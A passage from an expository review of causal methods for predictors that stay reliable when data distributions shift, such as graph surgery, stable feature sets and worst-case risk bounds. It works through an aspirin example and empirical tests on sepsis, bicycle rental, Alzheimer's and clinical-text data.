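| Training: M is 1 for three quarters of cases with target −1 or 1, and one quarter of cases with target 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
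| M is 1 only when the target is 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| M is always 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Selecting the predictor with the lowest source error gives graph surgery, which has the higher worst-case error. No predictor can have a worst-case error below 2/3, because neither feature is informative when M is always 0.

The two examples have the same graph but opposite answers, so a developer cannot determine from the graph alone which predictor is safer. The size of the differences also matters. In the second example, choosing the stable blanket lowers the worst-case error by 1/12 but raises the training error by 5/12. A developer would have to give great weight to the error in the second environment to accept this.

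### Bounding the error of a given predictor

We can bound how badly a particular predictor could do without proving that a method is optimal. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* uses source data and a selection diagram, which may include hidden common causes, to compute an upper bound on a classifier's risk in an unseen environment.

The bound can be computed even though hidden variables could take any form, because when the recorded variables have only finitely many values, a hidden influence matters only through the function it selects. Suppose a yes-or-no feature X affects a yes-or-no target. In each case, the target is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Combining these four functions with the two values of X gives eight types of case, so any model of the two variables reduces to eight proportions. If a mechanism is the same in the source and the new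 environment, the corresponding proportions must also be the same. The bound is the highest risk among all models that meet these constraints and reproduce the source data. For larger problems, the paper replaces the lists of proportions with neural networks that share parameters wherever the environments share a mechanism.

This fills a gap in the aspirin calculation, which used cancer risks for smokers and non-smokers that a developer cannot learn from the records. In the least favourable model that fits the records, the hidden cause completely determines who has cancer. The source hospital then gives aspirin to 68% of patients with cancer and 44% of the others, and another hospital could give it to any share of either group. The highest risks under this model are as follows.

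| Predictor | Worst case with the true smoking risks | Worst case over all models that fit the records |
|---|---|---|
| Graph surgery | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| Conditional, fitted in the source hospital | 0.164 | 0.187 |
| Adjusted surgery rule | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Base rate | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The source records therefore guarantee almost no improvement over the base rate for the conditional predictor. Graph surgery keeps a clear advantage. The adjusted rule's bound does not change, because its errors are highest for aspirin takers both among patients with cancer and among those without. A developer could confirm from the source records alone that no rule has a lower worst-case risk.

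Another example from the same paper shows that a predictor can have a low worst-case error without using a stable set of features. In the simulation where a classifier based on direct causes had an error rate of 20%, a third classifier used a single effect of the target. This feature equals the target in 90% of cases and an unstable variable in the rest. The classifier's error rates were 3% and 5% in the training environments and 4% in the new one. The conditional distribution of the target given this feature is unstable, but the error rate cannot exceed 10%, however the unstable variable changes. The paper also proposes an iterative method, Causal Robust Optimization, that searches for the predictor with the lowest such bound.

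### Where the assumptions differ

The results above cover different problems, and part of the disagreement comes from this.

| Source | Hidden common causes | Target's own mechanism | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | Allowed | Fixed in Theorems 3 and 4, may change in Theorem 5 | Known |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Fixed | Learned from several environments |
| Kühne and colleagues | None in the main theorems | Fixed | Known, or approximated from several environments |
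| *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* | Allowed | May change | Known |

Liu and colleagues' method requires no graph in advance, but every mutable mechanism must change at least once in the training data. If all the training hospitals prescribe aspirin in the same way, the method would treat prescribing as fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this problem because the modeller supplies the list of mutable variables.

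Defenders of graph surgery can also point out that the objection concerns its selection rule more than its predictors. In both counterexamples that go against it, the safer predictor is the base rate (or the plain average), which is already among the algorithm's candidates. The algorithm could choose among the same candidates by estimated worst-case risk instead of validation loss. It would still not produce the adjusted rule in the aspirin example, which is not a candidate, but the possible gain there is tiny.

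The argument for surgery is stronger when there are hidden common causes. Kühne and colleagues extend part of their theory to graphs with such causes and find that these graphs may have no single best stable set. In their linear example, the target affects X1 with strength a, and a mutable variable X2 affects X3. One hidden cause links X1 with X2, and another links the target with X3. The sets {X1} and {X2, X3} are both stable, but the set of all three features is not.

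| Squared error | a = 2 | a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A function of X1 and X3 − X2 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Kühne and colleagues note that the function in the last row is stable and outperforms the predictors based on either feature set. Graph surgery produces this same function by intervening on X2 and conditioning on X1 and X3. The function's error is the same in every environment, so by the earlier argument no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. A method that only chooses among sets of features would not find it.

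Subbaswamy and colleagues argue for stability because they want a predictor that a developer can train in any environment and use in any other. This argument does not require the stable predictor to have the lowest worst-case error. To choose a predictor by its worst-case error, the developer must also decide which extreme policies to guard against, and the result can depend on policies that no hospital would adopt, such as using the accurate test only on healthy people.

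None of the theorems covers the yes-or-no aspirin graph. A hidden common cause links aspirin use with cancer, the do-operator cannot be removed, and the drug's effect on pain differs between patients with and without cancer. The version of Kühne and colleagues' first condition that allows hidden causes also fails, because chest pain remains informative under every prescribing policy. Graph surgery may be nearly optimal or clearly worse than the base rate, depending on the probabilities, so a developer has to calculate or bound its worst-case error case by case.

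The same is true when the target's mechanism may change. If both prescribing and the cancer rate can vary without limit in the aspirin example, always predicting 0.25 has a worst-case risk of 0.56, which occurs in a hospital where every patient has cancer. Always predicting 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 everywhere. Surgery with a flat prior has a lower worst-case risk, 0.22, and a slightly different prior would lower it further.

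## What tests on real data show

A method that relies on a causal graph can fail on real data in ways a simulation would not show. The researcher knows that the graph is right in a simulation, but nobody knows the whole graph behind real data.

### Sepsis at one hospital

Subbaswamy and Saria tested counterfactual normalization on sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. They used records from 27,633 patients at their university's hospital, 388 of whom had sepsis that disrupted blood clotting. The main feature was INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The other features were age, seven chronic conditions such as liver disease, and five treatments given in the previous 24 hours, including aspirin, anticoagulants and plasma transfusions. These treatments change INR, so a treated patient's reading can be normal despite sepsis or abnormal without it.

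They had no data from a second hospital, so they created the shift themselves. They set aside a third of the patients as an unaltered test population. From the rest, they discarded, with probability 0.9, each treated patient who did not have sepsis, then trained on two thirds of those who remained and tested on the other third. They repeated this 100 times. Among treated patients with the same features, the odds of sepsis are ten times as high in the altered data as in the original. A model trained on the altered data therefore learns that treatment is a strong sign of sepsis.

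INR was corrected by fitting an additive equation, with an extra term for the variation it did not explain, and then subtracting the estimated effects of treatments, chronic conditions and age. The normalized model was a logistic regression on corrected INR, chronic conditions and age.

The table gives the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and recall is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the base rate, which is 0.01 or 0.02 here.

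| Model | AUC, altered data | AUC, original data | AUPRC, altered data | AUPRC, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with all recorded features | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Normalized | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Normalized plus unstable features | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The normalized model was less accurate on data like its training data but more accurate on the original population. Adding the unstable features back eliminated this benefit. Subbaswamy and Saria suggest that the selection created an association so strong that the third model did not learn to use the corrected INR.

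However, discarding patients without sepsis also raised the base rate from 1.4% to 2%. The normalized model was therefore not fully stable, and it would overstate the odds of sepsis in the original population by about 40%. The change in base rate also makes the AUPRC scores harder to compare, because precision falls when a disease is rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well. Going from 2% to 1.4% would lower a precision of 0.38 to 0.30 and a precision of 0.45 to 0.36, though the fall would be smaller for a model whose precision varies with recall. The lower base rate could therefore explain all of the normalized model's fall in AUPRC, but less than half of the baseline's. The AUC results support this reading, because AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it stayed at 0.96 for the normalized model but fell for the baseline.

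Subbaswamy and Saria treated only INR and the treatments as vulnerable. This is correct only if treatment does not depend on age or chronic conditions. Older patients are more likely to take anticoagulants. If that was true in this dataset, discarding treated patients also changed the relation between age and sepsis, which the normalized model uses.

### Bicycle rentals in different seasons

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested graph surgery on two years of hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme, 17,379 in total. The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity and wind speed. They treated each season of each year as an environment. They trained on three seasons, tested on the fourth season of the same year, and repeated each test on 20 random subsamples.

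Nobody knows the true graph for this problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed that the season changes temperature, humidity and wind, and that unrecorded factors related to time affect both the weather and rentals. In their graph, no stable set of features exists, but the surgery estimator is identifiable.

They compared it with ordinary regression, with the feature selection method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and with anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The table gives mean squared errors.

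| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Feature selection | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | **20.5** | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | **23.2** | **23.2** | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **29.9** |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | **28.2** |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | **32.2** | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | **39.2** | 46.1 | 39.5 |
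| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | **46.7** | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | **44.4** |

Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues write that it tends to beat ordinary regression in seasons 3 and 4 of each year, where regression does badly, and they attribute this to stability. Surgery did beat regression in three of those four tests. The exception was season 3 of year 2, where regression had its highest error of the eight tests and surgery's error was 7.1 higher still. That difference is larger than surgery's three gains over regression combined.

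The average error over the eight tests was 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for ordinary regression, 34.7 for graph surgery and 38.3 for feature selection. Graph surgery also had the highest single error, although the main reason to use it is to protect against bad cases. Anchor regression was never worse than ordinary regression. Subbaswamy and colleagues say this is expected, because limited shifts are a reasonable assumption for the weather. They object, however, that the user has to choose the limit.

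They also take the poor results of feature selection as some support for their graph, but this support is weak because feature selection came within 0.5 of ordinary regression in five of the eight tests.

The graph has no arrow from season to rentals, which means season can affect rentals only through the weather. More tourists in summer would violate this assumption. The target would then be mutable, and the estimator used here would lose its guarantee. The results cannot show whether this happened or whether the linear models for each term fitted badly.

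### Alzheimer's disease in different age groups

Liu and colleagues used data from an Alzheimer's research cohort to predict patients' scores on a questionnaire about everyday activities. The features were the volumes of 22 brain regions from MRI scans and demographic and genetic information. They split the patients into seven age groups, from under 60 to over 85, and treated each group as an environment. They ran the experiment three times, each time training on four randomly chosen groups and testing on the other three.

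The causal graph learned from the data has three mutable brain regions, including the hippocampus, which shrinks early in the disease. The graph does not meet the condition under which using all the stable features is known to be safest, so it is a real test case for the claim that the choice of features matters.

| Method | Highest error in any test group | Standard deviation of error between groups |
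|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction from all features | 1.399 | 0.299 |
| Selection of stable features | 1.165 | 0.198 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 0.159 |
| Graph surgery, chosen by validation loss | 1.069 | 0.129 |
| Graph surgery, chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 | 0.038 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they choose among the same kind of predictor. Intervening on the mutable regions accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary prediction, and choosing by estimated worst-case risk accounts for the rest. Choosing this way lowered the highest error by 17%, compared with 2% in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

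In this dataset, candidate predictors with lower estimated worst-case risk tended to have lower maximum errors in the test groups. Those with lower validation loss in the training groups had a slight tendency toward higher maximum errors. Noise alone would make a ranking by validation loss uninformative, but it would not usually reverse it.

The dataset is small for such a search, with 757 patients in seven groups and only 27 in the youngest group. The largest error among the three test groups may often come from one of the smallest groups, where a few unusual patients can change the error a lot. Three random splits are too few to tell how much of the 17% would remain with other patients. All the patients also belong to one research cohort, so the test covers differences in age but not in equipment or clinical practice.

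### Text classifiers and the back-door formula

Researchers in text classification arrived at a related method in a different way. Suppose a classifier has to detect a property that is more common in documents from some sources than from others. The classifier may learn to recognise the source from its style and base its prediction on that.

Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), adapted a formula that Pearl uses to estimate causal effects. If X is the text, T the label and K the recorded confounder, the prediction is

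prediction(X) = Σₖ P(T | X, K=k) · P(K=k).

One trains a logistic regression with both the text and K as inputs. For a new document, one averages the model's predictions over every possible value of K, weighted by how common each value was in training, so the document's own K is not needed. Words that only reveal the source get little weight, because K already accounts for the difference between sources. In one setting, Landeiro and Culotta raised accuracy from 60% to 81%.

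The resulting classifier is usually more robust than an ordinary one, but it may not be strictly stable. If the label influences the text, P(T | X, K) changes whenever the label becomes more common in one source. The weighting method described earlier avoids this problem by making the label independent of the confounder, as long as the way the label and source affect the text doesn't change.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to 4,405 extracts from clinical notes, 2,528 from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC. The task was to detect documented drug abuse, which appeared in 41.1% of the Washington extracts and 19.8% of the MIMIC extracts. This gap probably reflects how the two sites sampled their notes.

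The training set had 2,000 extracts, with positive rates of 50% in Washington and 20% in MIMIC. A classifier that recognises the source would give a risk of 50% or 20% to an extract with no useful content except its style. If half the training extracts came from each site, the adjusted classifier would give it 35% in either case. Each test set had 500 extracts, and the sets were drawn so that the ratio between the two sites' rates varied widely. The overall share of positive extracts stayed fixed, so the AUPRC scores do not have the problem that affects the sepsis study.

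When the classifiers used the presence or absence of individual words, the AUPRC ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 with the adjustment and from 0.87 to 0.95 without it. The adjustment raised the AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 when drug abuse became much more common in the MIMIC extracts than in the Washington ones. It lowered the AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the original difference between the sites grew. The unadjusted classifiers then had the same advantage that a conditional predictor has in the aspirin example when prescribing follows smoking even more closely than in training.

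The adjustment worked less well with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each extract into 384 numbers. It still improved scores by 0.04 to 0.06 at the extreme, but the adjusted scores varied more than those based on individual words. Ding and colleagues tried only one pair of training rates, so the size of the benefit may differ for other mixtures.

In *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) tested their method both in controlled experiments with artificial shifts and in natural experiments, where the relation between confounder and label changed abruptly or gradually without their intervention. They report that it beat the baselines in both settings, over six datasets in total. They also warn about errors in the recorded confounder and about adjusting for variables that are not confounders.

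*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) proposes using a second classifier to predict the confounder when nobody recorded it. Mistakes by that classifier should leave part of the confounding in place, as errors in the smoking record did. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides software for testing how well text classifiers perform under such changes between sources, and links the problem to counterfactual invariance.

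### A physical test with an incomplete graph

Kühne and colleagues tested predictors on a laboratory tunnel with a coloured light source and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict whether the first infrared sensor read above a threshold, using the settings of the light source and the readings at the second and third positions. At the third position, a lamp and a polarising filter changed the readings depending on the target, in a different way in each environment.

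Five predictors were trained on 10,000 observations from each of three environments. A simulated opponent then picked, from up to 24 settings of the lamp and filter, the one that lowered the average prediction most. When the opponent had many settings to choose from, the predictor that used every feature had the highest error. Predictors that used the light source and the second position had the lowest error as long as the opponent had at least five settings. One of these predictors came from a method that found the features by comparing the training environments, without a graph.

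The device's documentation gives part of its causal graph. Someone who read it as the full graph would conclude that the sensors are independent once the light settings are known, and would predict from the light settings alone. Tests on the training data rejected this independence. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light in the room. The predictor based on the incomplete graph ignored the second position and had a higher error in the reference environment than the predictor based on the larger stable set.

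This experiment used a real device, but the researchers controlled the shifts. It tested the choice of stable features and not graph surgery itself.

### What a missing arrow does to the guarantee

In the light tunnel, the incomplete graph cost accuracy. A missing arrow can also make a predictor unstable without any warning from the algorithm.

In the earlier case where unrecorded heart disease causes chest pain and affects who takes aspirin, P(T | C, do(A)) is not identifiable. A modeller who omits the arrow A ↔ C still derives the formula P(T) · P(C | T, A).

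To see the effect of this one mistake, suppose smoking plays no role, a quarter of patients have cancer, and half have heart disease, independently of cancer. Among aspirin takers, the probability of chest pain is as follows.

| | Heart disease | No heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No cancer | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of patients with heart disease and 20% of the others. At the target hospital, heart patients usually take a different drug, and the figures are 20% and 80%. In the source hospital, 80% of aspirin takers therefore have heart disease, so

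P(C=1 | T=1, A=1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

P(C=1 | T=0, A=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

For a patient with aspirin and chest pain, the formula gives a cancer risk of

0.25 × 0.66 / (0.25 × 0.66 + 0.75 × 0.42) ≈ 0.34.

In the target hospital, the two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.18, and the same formula gives 0.50. This is also the true frequency there, so a tool from the source hospital would understate these patients' risk by about a third. The correct interventional prediction is 0.40 in both hospitals, but nobody can compute it from the records. The algorithm would return the formula and label it stable, which follows correctly from the wrong graph it was given.

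If the modeller fails to mark a mutable variable, the proof of Proposition 1 fails at a different step. Suppose hospitals differ in how nurses record chest pain (C), but the modeller drew no arrow from S to C. Intervening on aspirin deletes only the arrows into aspirin, so S → C remains in the true graph. Conditioning on chest pain then opens the path S → C ← T, and the prediction depends on the hospital again.

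### Checking a claim of stability

Some mistakes in a graph contradict the training data, as in the light tunnel, but the heart disease mistake does not if the data come from one hospital. The wrong graph has an edge between every pair of its three variables (aspirin, cancer and pain), so it fits any distribution of them and implies no independence that a test could reject.

With data on diagnosed patients from two hospitals, a developer can fit the predictor separately in each and compare the predictions for the same kind of patient. If the formula is stable, the predictions should differ only by sampling error, but here they are 0.34 and 0.50. Comparing the final predictions is better than comparing the separate terms, because the terms of a front-door formula can change while their combination stays the same. Comparing error rates can also mislead, because a stable rule can have different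 error rates in different hospitals.

Such a comparison would need about 260 cancer patients on aspirin from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.66 and 0.54 at the usual 5% level. With groups as small as those in the Alzheimer's study, finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. The comparison also requires two hospitals that differ in the mechanism that may change later.

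Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, propose a way to check a model's robustness without data from a second site. The user chooses a conditional distribution that may shift, such as how doctors order tests, and holds other parts of the data distribution fixed. The method then finds the subpopulation of a chosen size in the existing evaluation data on which the model performs worst, and estimates the model's error there. The estimator corrects for errors in the machine learning models it relies on, so its precision improves at the usual statistical rate as the dataset grows, even if those models' estimates improve more slowly.

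We can apply the idea to the original aspirin example, where a new prescribing policy changes how many patients with and without cancer take aspirin. Suppose we keep half of each group in the source hospital's data, selecting patients by aspirin use to make the error as high as possible. The conditional predictor's Brier score rises from 0.143 to 0.171, and graph surgery's from 0.150 to 0.164. The conditional predictor therefore has the lower error in an ordinary test, but graph surgery has the lower error in this one. The calculation uses the patients' diagnoses but no record of who smokes.

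This check covers only the shift that the user specifies. It holds P(C | T, A) fixed, so it would miss the heart disease problem and any change in how nurses record pain. It also selects only from patients already in the data, so it cannot show how a model would treat a combination of features that never occurs there.

### Use outside research

None of these studies reports anyone using graph surgery or counterfactual normalization to make decisions about real cases. The closest examples from practice involve the simpler step of dropping an unstable feature, and Kühne and colleagues describe two of them.

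Google stopped using the keywords that website owners attach to their pages to rank search results, because owners filled them with irrelevant terms. The credit scoring company FICO faced a similar problem. Some firms charge people to be added to a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which improves their credit record without changing how they repay debts. In 2007, FICO announced that its next model would exclude accounts on which a person is only an authorised user. After warnings that this might break a US rule on accounts shared by spouses, FICO gave these accounts less weight instead.

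According to a study that Kühne and colleagues cite, excluding these accounts would make no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it would significantly reduce accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own, about whom the lender knows least.
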